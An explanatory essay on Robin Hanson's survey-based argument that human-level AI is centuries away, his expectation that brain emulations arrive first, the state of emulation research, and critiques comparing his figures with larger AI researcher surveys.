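# Robin Hanson's case for long AI timelines

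## What Hanson asked AI researchers and how the answers became centuries

Robin Hanson is an American economist who has argued since 2012 that human-level AI is probably centuries away. Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, about as well as they do. Forecasters call an estimate of when it will arrive a timeline, and Hanson's is unusually long; AI researchers in larger surveys have given timelines of decades. Hanson based his on the answers researchers gave when he asked them, mostly in person between 2012 and 2017, how far their own subfield had moved towards human ability in the past twenty years. Most said a tenth of the way or less. At that pace, covering the remaining distance would take hundreds of years.

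The forecast is about conventional AI, which people build by writing or training software. Hanson expects software copies of human brains to arrive sooner. His book about them, *The Age of Em* (2016), relies on the same informal answers, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) pointed out.

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson recalled reading about impressive new AI demonstrations in 1983, when he was a 25-year-old physics student. He decided that machines must be close to outthinking people and left for Silicon Valley. He later wrote that this judgment was "quite wrong" and that equally striking demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He worked on AI from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA, before taking a doctorate in social science and turning to economics. George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* page credits him with pioneering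 prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

### Two ways to forecast

Hanson described his calculation as an "outside view", a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman explained it with an example from the 1970s, when he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, what had happened to similar teams at the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman's team took eight years to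 finish the book.

The team first took the inside view, forecasting from its own outline and progress so far. In his second answer, Fox took the outside view, setting those details aside and forecasting from the record of similar cases. He had known that record all along, which is the point most relevant to Hanson's survey. His own written guess had still been about two years, like everyone else's, because nobody had yet asked him the question that would bring the record to mind.

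### The question and the people

The survey began at the 2012 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Specialists in probability had founded that meeting when mainstream AI had little room for their work. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson recalled that someone at a larger conference in 1991 had asked how his talk could be AI, since it used mathematics. In 2012 he was back among the probability specialists with a paper on prediction markets, and the other talks made him think about how far the field had come. He was most impressed by a system that wrote sentences describing simple videos. Human judges had rated 2,247 pairings of a video with a sentence. They judged the sentence true in 26.7% of the pairings and said it described a salient event in 7.9%. Hanson thought this was a good result, given how hard the problem is.

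He then asked how far the field had come in the previous two decades, compared with "how far we have to go to reach human level abilities". For the probability-related areas he knew best, he guessed 5-10% of the distance, with no noticeable acceleration. He thought one could even say progress had slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a large step. A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. If their figure was typical, Hanson wrote, there was probably at least a century to go, "and maybe a great many centuries". He suggested that senior experts in other areas estimate the progress in theirs.

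Over the next five years he collected those estimates himself, from people he happened to meet. He asked one speaker at the Singularity Summit and heard another answer at a conference on artificial general intelligence. Three came from a National Science Foundation workshop on social computing. Others came from a private event, a closed academic workshop and a closed meeting, and one came from a man who had just heard Hanson give a talk. He added each answer to the bottom of the original post, where he names fourteen people. The sample was not random, and Hanson did not say how many other people he asked without getting a usable answer.

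Hanson's one rule was that people should judge their field "as it was conceived twenty years ago". Research areas split, merge and take new names, and those with a name and a conference today are disproportionately the ones where something worked. An expert who rated only those areas would leave out the dead ends that absorbed much of the past twenty years' effort. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post on Hanson's argument, accepts that the rule guards against recent fads but adds that it also excludes some changes in focus that reflect "increased wisdom". Hanson wrote the rule down only after the answers of October 2013, and it is unclear whether each person heard the question in those terms.

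### The answers

The year is the one in which Hanson added the answer to his post. A dash means that he reported nothing about acceleration.

| Person | Year | Subfield | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | 2012 | Probability-related areas | 5-10% | None noticeable |
| A few conference attendees | 2012 | Uncertainty in AI | 5-10% | None noticeable |
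| Melanie Mitchell | 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable |
| Murray Shanahan | 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| Wendy Hall | 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | – |
| Claire Cardie | 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | – |
| Boi Faltings | 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | – |
| Aaron Dollar | 2014 | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | Yes |
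| Peter Norvig | 2014 | Speech, translation, search | No single figure | – |
| Timothy Meese | 2014 | Early vision in humans | About 5% | Slowing |
| Francesca Rossi | 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing |
| Margaret Boden | 2015 | None in particular | 5% | – |
| David Kelley | 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Yes, in the last 2-3 years |
| Henry Kautz | 2016 | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now beyond it | – |
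| Henry Kautz | 2016 | Language | 10% | Yes, in the last five years |
| Jeff Legault | 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Yes, in the last five years |
| Thore Husfeldt | 2017 | Explanation that humans can understand | Less than 0.5% | – |

Several of these answers fit the question badly. Constraint satisfaction means finding values for many variables that obey a set of rules, as in drawing up a timetable. Computers were already better at this than people in the 1990s, so there was no gap left to measure. Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, agreed with both Cardie and Faltings and then reviewed his areas one by one. Speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, and search had far surpassed people at finding relevant pages, but answering deeper questions still had far to go. His answer can't be converted into a percentage. Boden, who wrote a 1977 book on AI, gave 5%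 without tying it to any subfield. Meese studies how people see and does not work on AI, so his 5% presumably describes progress in understanding human vision rather than in building machines that can see.

Researchers in closely related areas also disagreed somewhat. Faltings and Kautz said constraint satisfaction had reached or passed human level decades ago, while Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said 10%. Cardie gave language 20% in 2013, and Kautz gave it 10% in 2016, despite three more years of progress. Researchers evidently meant different things by "human level", depending on which of a field's tasks they had in mind.

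### From fractions to years

Turning a fraction into a date takes linear extrapolation, the assumption that each future year covers the same share of the distance as the average past year. If a subfield covered a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, and twenty of those have gone:

years left = 20/*f* − 20

If 20 years of progress covered 5% of the distance, the whole distance takes 400 years at the same pace, and 380 remain. An answer of 1% leaves 1,980 years, 10% leaves 180, and 20% leaves 80. Hanson's wording could also mean distance covered as a share of the distance remaining, in which case 5% leaves 400 years. The 20-year difference hardly matters for answers this small.

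AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, applied this calculation to the whole list in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI). It also subtracted the years between each answer and 2020, so that every result counts from 2020. Mitchell's 5%, given in 2012, becomes 380 − 8 = 372 years. Shanahan's 10% from the same year becomes 172, and Cardie's 20% from 2013 becomes 73.

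AI Impacts reported a median of 372 years, which would put human-level AI in 2392. The table gives the same median if one excludes Hanson's own estimate and Norvig's reply, leaving fifteen answers. This calculation counts the two on constraint satisfaction as already at human level, uses 7.5% for the conference attendees, and treats "less than 1%" as 1% and "less than 0.5%" as 0.5%. In order, the years from 2020 are then 0, 0, 73, 172, 175, 176, 239, 372, 374, 375, 375, 376, 1,973, 1,974 and 3,977. The median is the eighth answer, Mitchell's.

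The last two digits mean little. Five people gave the round number 5%, and with answers that low, a small change makes a large difference to the result. An answer of 4% would have meant 480 years left, and 6% would have meant 313. The median is also next to a gap in the estimates. Without Meese, who studies people, and Boden, who named no subfield, it falls to the conference attendees' answer, about 239 years.

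Only Cardie's answer and the two on constraint satisfaction imply less than a century to go, which requires a subfield to have covered more than a sixth of the distance in its twenty years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), a set of short forecasts, Hanson said that without brain emulations, computers as capable as the brain would take "two to four centuries". Answers of 10% and 5% imply roughly that range.

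The estimate depends heavily on two assumptions, both stated by AI Impacts. One is that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Taken literally, this makes the estimate too short, since half the subfields would still be below human level at that point. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson applied his two to four centuries to the typical subfield and expected most to need longer.

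The other assumption is that the pace of progress is steady, and the respondents disagreed about this. Nine of the fifteen included a view on acceleration. Three reported no change, two a slowdown and four a speed-up. The dates of these answers are more informative than the totals, because all three reports of no change are from 2012 and all four reports of acceleration are from 2014 or later. Three of the four people who reported acceleration said it was recent, with Kelley placing it in the previous two or three years and Kautz and Legault in the previous five. A recent burst barely changes an average taken over two decades, so if the burst was the start of a faster period, the formula gives dates that are too late. The formula can't be used to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a temporary one.

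According to the text at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), only one person observed acceleration, in the slowest-moving subfield. The table further down the page lists four people who did. The text is most likely out of date, because Dollar's was the only such answer listed when the page first went up in December 2014, and the table grew afterwards while the text stayed the same.

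### Why ask about the past

Hanson knew that AI researchers give much shorter times when asked directly for a date. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he said that they usually answer forty or fifty years and that the question is whether to believe them. He had doubts partly because the answers change with the wording. As he recalled, a survey that asked when most people would lose their jobs got times about twice as long as one that asked when computers could do almost everything. He thought the two dates should be close together, because employers will use computers for whatever computers do more cheaply.

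Hanson's explanation draws on construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. People considering something broad and far off tend to reason from a simple theory, with too much confidence, and to leave out messy detail. In Hanson's example, people readily predict that they will have a happy marriage but hesitate when asked whether their present relationship will go well next week, because they can already see next week's difficulties. The question of when AI will match humans is also broad and distant. A researcher who has spent twenty years on robot hands has no special knowledge of the answer and will fall back on a general impression of the field.

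The same researcher, when asked what has happened to robot hands in those twenty years, answers from memory, recalling the problems that looked easy and are still unsolved. This is the one area where the researcher knows more than almost anyone. With his textbook teams, Fox likewise answered one question with a guess and the other from experience. Hanson also thinks long service matters because it protects people from being carried away by demonstrations. When the program AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, newcomers could conclude that the rest would soon follow, but Hanson said a veteran can list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most real tasks.

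This is a good argument for preferring one question to the other, but a weaker one for calling the resulting calculation an outside view. Fox compared one project with several others that had finished or failed, and no one has a similar set of finished attempts at human-level AI. Hanson extrapolates from AI's own past rate of progress, and the definition by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo that he quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Beware the Inside View* lists "extrapolating current trends" among the habits of the inside view. Kahneman's team had done some of that too, using the time its first two chapters had taken. Its forecast was far too short, partly because those chapters were the easy ones.

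Hanson had heard a version of this complaint years before the survey. In 2005 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, told him on a mailing list that an outside view needs an obvious set of similar cases, as the textbook had, and that there is none for the arrival of AI. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that inside forecasts fail so regularly that a rough outside view is usually "a big improvement", and that simple linear models often beat expert intuition even though the world is not linear. The survey applies that idea by taking one number from each expert and extrapolating from it in a straight line.

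By 2019 Hanson had added a condition, telling AI Impacts that past rates of progress are a guide as long as the field remains in a similar "regime", with the same kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives. If the regime changes, he said, "then past experience is not relevant".

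## Why Hanson expects brain emulations first

Hanson expects brain emulations, or ems, to arrive before conventional AI. Ems are software copies of particular human brains, and their arrival is the largest change of regime in his forecast. *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by them.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

In his talk *The Age of Em*, which shares its title with his book, Hanson compared brain emulation to moving old software onto a new computer. One way to do this is to study the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same things. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one. The old program then runs as before, and nobody has to know how it works.

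Emulating a brain takes three technologies. The first is a scan of a particular brain, detailed enough in space and chemistry to show which cells, of which types, connect to which. The second is a model of how each type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. The third is cheap, fast computers with many processors working in parallel. Hanson argued that the assembled model would respond to inputs as the original brain does. If connected to ears and a mouth, it could hold a conversation, and someone would have to convince it that it was the copy, because it would remember being human a moment before the scan.

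Researchers would still have to understand individual cells, but not how billions of cells together produce a plan or a sentence, a shortcut that conventional AI lacks. Hanson's main uncertainty was how much detail the models would need. If they had to follow the chemistry deep inside each cell, modelling would take longer and computers would have to be cheaper. He thought even the worst case would take roughly a century.

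### An argument about order

The typical AI subfield will take two to four centuries to reach human-level ability, by the survey's estimate. Hanson argues in the book that human-level AI requires this ability in most subfields, so conventional methods will take at least that long. Brain emulations look feasible to him within about a century, so he expects them first.

Hanson does not think the date is central. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that he gives a figure of about a century because people ask for one. The book's premise would hold "even if ems take many centuries", as long as they came before conventional AI and any comparable social disruption.

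Whether ems come first depends on when both ems and conventional AI arrive, and the survey of AI researchers provides a date only for conventional AI. If ems took five centuries, the survey would no longer imply that they come first. Even if ems take one century, conventional AI would arrive before them if it progressed more than two to four times as fast as the survey implies, which is a narrow margin for a forecast about centuries.

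Hanson also reached the two dates by different methods. For emulation, he listed what was missing and judged how long it would take to develop, much as Kahneman's textbook team did. None of the people he surveyed specialised in scanning brains or modelling their cells. The closest was Meese, the vision researcher, whose answer was about 5%. Hanson could reply that emulation does not need a theory of vision, but his estimate of a century would still not be based on a measured rate of progress.

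Hanson has a second reason to expect a large change within about a century. In his account of economic history, the forager economy doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farming economy about every thousand years, and the industrial economy about every fifteen years. Each transition between eras took less time than the economy had previously taken to double. If the pattern held, another jump of similar size would come in the next century or so, and the economy would then double about once a month. Two past jumps are limited evidence, and the pattern doesn't show what would cause the next one. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he called emulations "a good guess".

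Ems could produce such growth because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. Today, doubling a factory's machines without adding staff gains little, but an em is a computer file that anyone with the hardware can copy. Wages would fall to barely more than the cost of running an em, and humans would retire and live on the returns from their capital. Most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive people, typically running at a thousand times human speed. They would experience careers of about a century, though the whole em era might last only a year or two of calendar time.

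### How soon conventional AI would follow

Some readers accepted that ems would come first but objected that conventional AI would follow within hours, leaving no em era worth studying. Hanson answered by counting the economic doublings left before conventional AI arrives. Economies grow mainly through innovation, so an economy doubles when abilities across its sectors have on average doubled. If AI keeps its usual pace relative to other sectors, it will need the same number of doublings no matter how fast the economy grows.

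An economy that doubles every fifteen years doubles twenty times in three centuries. If ems arrive halfway through those doublings, ten remain, and an economy that doubles monthly would complete them in ten months. Hanson counted those months as at least ten subjective centuries, because he expects ems to run fast enough to fit a century-long career into one doubling. At the typical speed he gave MIT IDE, a thousand times human speed, ems would experience a month as about 83 years and ten months as a little over eight centuries, which is still plenty of time for them to have a history.

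For humans it is less than a year, so Hanson's estimate of centuries applies only to a world without ems. If ems arrive a hundred years from now, two of the three centuries of progress would remain. That is about thirteen doublings, and at one a month, conventional AI would follow about thirteen months later. On Hanson's assumptions, then, when conventional AI arrives depends mostly on when ems do.

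Hanson considered reasons why AI might progress faster or slower than the rest of the economy. Researchers could inspect the circuits of an em and experiment on them, which might help them write conventional AI. Hanson doubted that this would even double the rate of progress, since programmers learn little from reading other people's tangled code, but if it did, the ten doublings would fall to five. Other factors would slow AI relative to the economy. AI depends on improvements in computer hardware, which he expected to slow. Much of the em economy's growth would also come from making more ems rather than from innovation. If that accounted for half of the growth, the ten doublings would become twenty.

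### A million fast researchers

The strongest version of the objection is that ems could work on AI themselves. Once ems are cheap, a company could run a million of them as researchers, each a hundred times better than the average researcher and a million times faster. In this scenario, only a thousand average researchers had worked on the problem at any one time, so the company would have a thousand times as many. Together, these three factors would make progress a hundred billion times faster, so three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

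Hanson first replied that an em running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much. This team would therefore cost as much as a trillion ems at human speed. If the em economy began with a workforce the size of today's world population, about eight billion, it would need seven doublings to reach a trillion workers. It would need about fourteen before the team made up only one percent of the workforce, which would take more than a year at one doubling a month.

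Recent estimates of computing needs make this obstacle look larger. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates that running one em at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. At its middle figure of 20,000 chips per em, all the AI computing power forecast for the end of 2027 could run 5,000 ems. Running a trillion would take 200 million times as much computing power. Hardware will improve, and these figures are for the first, least efficient ems. But a much smaller team could also start much sooner, so Hanson needs a further argument that extra researchers add little.

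He pointed to cases where people have measured how progress varies with the number of researchers. Progress seems to grow roughly as the square root of that number, so four times as many researchers make twice as much progress. This helps his argument less than it might seem to. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, so diminishing returns on that scale would lengthen the tenth of a second to three centuries divided by 316,000, or about eight hours, which is still "within hours".

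Hanson's case therefore relies more on his claims that most innovation happens outside formal research and that innovations in different fields depend on one another. He argued that if progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster. He saw little sign of this, though he acknowledged that studies vary. He also expected fast ems to speed up research in most other fields, so AI would gain only modestly on the rest of the economy.

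This evidence comes from whole economies, and AI may be an exception. Farmers and shopkeepers improve their methods by doing the work, so they have to wait for harvests and customers, while software experiments can run as fast as the computer allows. If AI research depends less on the outside world than most innovation does, ten doublings is too many. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book, called this part of the scenario among the most uncertain. The reviewer doubted that intelligence is hard enough to understand for ems to live through many subjective centuries before anyone built AI from scratch. Faster research by ems would shorten the em era, but ems would still come first, because they have to exist before they can do the research.

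### Where emulation stands

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation can match a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation must match them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up.

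The table uses their figures, except for the fly, where the neuron count and the map come from newer work described below.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Largest or most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | Basic movement in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
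| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Part of the visual cortex, about 230,000 neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

Berg, Beckett and colleagues mapped the male fly's central nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025). The work took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. When the map appeared in a journal in September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* described it as the largest brain map to date. The mouse and human samples contain a lot of tissue that nobody has checked. In the human sample, software identified about 16,000 cells, and the original release included 104 that people had proofread.

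The best test of a whole-brain model also comes from the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues published a model based on the wiring of more than 127,000 neurons from a female fly. They adjusted a single number, the strength of all synapses, until activating the sugar-sensing neurons produced the right response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it supports Hanson's idea that copying the wiring can substitute for understanding the whole. But the predictions were mainly about feeding and grooming. The simulated neurons were silent unless something stimulated them, and the model left out most of the chemical signals that change how neurons behave.

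In March 2026 a company called Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model cannot form memories. Lifelike movement is also weak evidence of a faithful copy. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), John Tuthill and three colleagues connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the simulated body of a fly. After they trained an artificial network to translate between the two, the body walked like a fly.

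Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons 2026) explains that the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron perhaps a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. The simulation showed that computers can nearly handle the scale of a human brain, but it did not copy any particular person's brain.

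Computing is therefore the closest to ready of Hanson's three technologies. Scanning works, and the main problem is scale. Zanichelli and colleagues report that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. But costs are falling quickly, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 for recent maps of small animals. Mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require one cent per neuron.

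The cell models are furthest behind. Researchers want recordings of each neuron's activity to calibrate them, but the best recordings cover only about half the neurons of a worm. In a mouse, light scatters too much to show single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep, so researchers will have to infer what most neurons do from their shape and chemistry. Nobody yet knows how well that works. The LessWrong memo identifies the rules by which neurons change over hours and days as the critical uncertainty. Imaging methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue, so no one can watch the same synapses change as an animal learns. A model without those rules might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it could not learn a job, as the ems in Hanson's scenario do.

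Schons, who led the 2025 report, thinks a well-validated emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic estimate is about $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s. He allows that each could cost ten times as much, and that the mouse could take up to ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. Simple extrapolation from the mouse puts the first human wiring map alone at about $100 billion, so his human estimate assumes that prices keep falling.

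Hanson's century, counted from the book's publication, ends in about 2116. Schons's optimistic date is nearly seventy years earlier, and even his longest delay would end in the late 2090s, so his estimates have emulation arriving on or ahead of Hanson's schedule. But Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, combining data from many brains, whereas Hanson's economy needs copies of particular people with their skills and memories intact. The estimates are also inside views, from a field that has fewer than 500 dedicated researchers and has not yet emulated a worm.

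Whether emulations will arrive before AI is more in doubt than when they will arrive. The memo's author broadly accepts Schons's dates but expects artificial general intelligence within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, which would put conventional AI first. Hanson now thinks emulations are only a bit more likely to come first than AI built on language models. If AI comes first, the memo's author expects emulation to follow after at least six months, and more realistically over a year, even with superintelligent help, because tissue must still be soaked, expanded and imaged under microscopes. Hanson calculated a similar gap, but with emulations arriving first.

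## Objections to the survey and to extrapolating from it

Critics of Hanson's survey objected to the way he gathered the answers and to the straight line he drew from them.

### Whom Hanson asked

Katja Grace's *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015) lists nine possible reasons why Hanson's question implied centuries when direct questions about dates gave decades. Several concern the sample. Only Hanson had asked how far the field had come, and with so few answers, he might by chance have asked people in slow subfields or researchers who are hard to impress. People willing to answer that question might also differ from people willing to name a date. Grace added that Hanson collected his answers in conversation and that they matched his own view, so he may inspire "modesty or agreement" in the people he talks to. He had published his own guess before most of them answered.

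Other reasons on Grace's list would apply to any sample. Researchers asked directly for a date might take the inside view and give one that is too early. They might expect a few fast subfields to produce human-level AI without the rest, or know of reasons for acceleration that a question about the past misses. Either question could also be so hard that the answers mean nothing. Grace wanted a larger survey to find out whether the question or the sample caused the difference.

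Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind Slate Star Codex, accused Hanson in 2016 of "isolated demands for rigor", meaning that he applied strict standards only to unwelcome evidence. Hanson had set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers in favour of informal conversations. But he relied on a few hopeful articles by futurists to date brain emulation and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientists. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that in his book he claims less expertise on how likely its scenario is than on what would follow from it. He did not respond to the complaint about the surveys.

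The formal polls had problems too. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed them in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. He found that the participants in most of them were not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had been picked without objective criteria, and he put Hanson's sample in the last group. The one exception was a poll of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answer was a 50% chance that machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2050. But better sampling would not fix another problem Muehlhauser suspected, which is that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say ten to fifty years, because anything sooner seems unrealistic and anything later seems overconfident.

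Peter McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor, thought Hanson and Alexander were each guarding against a real source of error, since careless sampling and ignoring the outside view both mislead people. After consulting advice from the forecasting writers Philip Tetlock and Nate Silver, he concluded that forecasters should welcome both approaches.

McCluskey was more critical of Hanson's use of the median subfield. The median is a reasonable choice if the subfields are tasks, such as vision, because human-level AI needs most of them. But if they are methods, one success can make the others obsolete. His example was that neural networks were already replacing genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection. Hanson's list mixes tasks with methods, though McCluskey found the answers fairly similar for both. He gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about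 when conventional AI would arrive.

### The question in a larger survey

AI Impacts ran a larger survey in 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. Some received a version of Hanson's question, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) credits to him. It described three levels of progress in the area they had worked in longest: the level when they started, the current level, and the level needed for "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied". They then estimated what fraction of the distance from the first level to the third the area had covered. The question covered each person's own time in the area, whereas Hanson had asked about a fixed twenty years.

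AI Impacts extrapolated from 107 answers and got a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the 372 years from Hanson's list. AI Impacts left out anyone who said their area had already reached human level, but that doesn't explain the difference, because dropping the two such answers from Hanson's list would only raise his median to 374 years. In the 2016 survey, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

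The same survey also asked directly for a date, and the median answer was 40 years from 2016, or 2056, the same year the extrapolation gave. Hanson had argued that asking about the past corrects the optimism of direct forecasts, but in this survey it made no difference. His long timeline therefore seems to result more from whom he asked than from what kind of question he asked. But the people he asked worked in a wider range of fields. The 2016 survey covered only machine learning, and nobody in it named analogical reasoning or knowledge representation, which were both on Hanson's list. If human-level AI needs progress in areas like these, a survey of machine learning researchers could miss the areas where progress is slowest.

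In a February 2020 email to AI Impacts, Hanson noted that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in a field, and suggested applying the same filter to the 2016 answers. Those estimates do rise steeply with experience.

| Group | Answers | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
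| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |
| Hanson's survey | 15 | 372 |

The filter removes only part of the gap, and the 142-year figure comes from eight people. The pattern may exist because veterans judge better, as Hanson believes. McCluskey (2017), in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, suggested that many newcomers might be chasing a fad and would leave before they became senior.

Alternatively, most of the progress may have been recent. Someone who entered computer vision in 1996 would average the slow years before deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) with the fast years after about 2012, while someone who entered in 2012 would have seen only the fast years. Both could be describing their experience accurately, and whose experience better predicts future progress depends on whether the fast pace lasts.

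The arithmetic could also produce the pattern by itself. Suppose researchers have only a vague sense that their area has come a bit more than a tenth of the way, and so give roughly the same percentage however long they have been in the field. The formula would then produce longer forecasts for those with longer careers. An answer of 12% over twenty years leaves 147 years to go, while 15% over five years leaves 28. Subtracting the four years from 2016 to 2020 gives 143 and 24, almost exactly the medians for the most and least experienced groups.

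*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for a lasting change. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that repeated the question about fractional progress. The median projection was 19 years, which points to 2042, whereas the 2016 answers had pointed to 2056. The projected date therefore moved fourteen years closer in seven years, when at a steady pace it would not have changed. Again, most respondents (60%) said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, while 17% said it had been faster in the first. But the median respondent had worked in the area for five years, so Hanson could make the same objection again.

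### How wording moves the dates

The 2023 survey supports Hanson's distrust of direct forecasts. Some of the researchers estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast put even odds at 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast put even odds at 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the two dates are 69 years apart.

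Grace and colleagues do not know why the two groups answered differently. The occupations group first considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Also, only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

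A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. People who gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away. When others gave the chance of this happening by particular years, their answers implied that the 50% point was 34 years away.

Most of the researchers were not forecasting specialists. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would exist. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites the wording effects as a reason not to rely on expert surveys. After seeing a similar gap in the 2016 results, McCluskey trusted every expert date less and widened his own range in both directions.

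These effects weaken the direct forecasts but give little support to Hanson's number. The extrapolation gives 19 years, close to the 24 years that researchers forecast for all tasks. Even the forecast for all occupations was only 93 years, a quarter of Hanson's median.

### Ten percent of the way to ten billion dollars

Alexander also argued that even if Hanson's respondents were perfectly representative and AI had covered 5-10% of the distance in the past twenty years, it should cover more in the next twenty, because the economy and research budgets will be larger and the tools better. In the book, Hanson again answered that research has diminishing returns. Alexander found that the study cited for this was about government spending on crop research, though McCluskey pointed out that Hanson also cites a study of all research spending in thirty countries. But diminishing returns still allow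 some speed-up, which Hanson's straight-line extrapolation leaves out.

Mark Xu and Carl Shulman, researchers who study AI forecasting, developed this into a stronger argument that begins with a savings account. One dollar growing at 10% a year takes 217 years to reach $1 billion, but only 24 more to reach $10 billion. A saver who took the first billion as a tenth of the progress and multiplied 217 years by ten would expect to wait about 2,170 years, instead of the actual 241.

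Hanson's formula would go wrong in the same way. In year 210 the account holds about $490 million, up from $73 million twenty years earlier. That growth is about 4% of the amount still needed in year 190, so the formula gives roughly 450 more years, when the account actually needs a little under 32.

Linear extrapolation works if the saver counts multiplications by ten instead of dollars. Reaching $10 billion takes ten of them, and at about 24 years each, that is about 241 years. So the example alone doesn't show that Hanson was wrong, because that depends on which scale his respondents had in mind. One of Grace's nine explanations was that they might be thinking of progress so far as a fraction of what is left, and expecting that fraction to grow exponentially. If they don't consider steady exponential growth to be acceleration, they could report 5% progress and a constant pace and still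 expect human-level AI within decades.

### What 372 more years of past trends would require

Xu and Shulman then noted that the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before Hanson's survey. A respondent who reported 5% progress was describing what the field achieved with that growth, so assuming the same pace for another 372 years also assumes that the growth continues.

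The cost of computation had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 10^48 times as much computation after 372 years. The world economy had been growing at about 3.5% a year, so there would also be more than 10^5 times as much money to spend. Together, these increases would give 10^53 times as much computing power. Training GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that Xu and Shulman took as the frontier, used about 10^23 operations, so a single training run at the end of the period would use 10^76. Xu and Shulman left out the rising share of the economy that goes to AI, which would make the number even larger.

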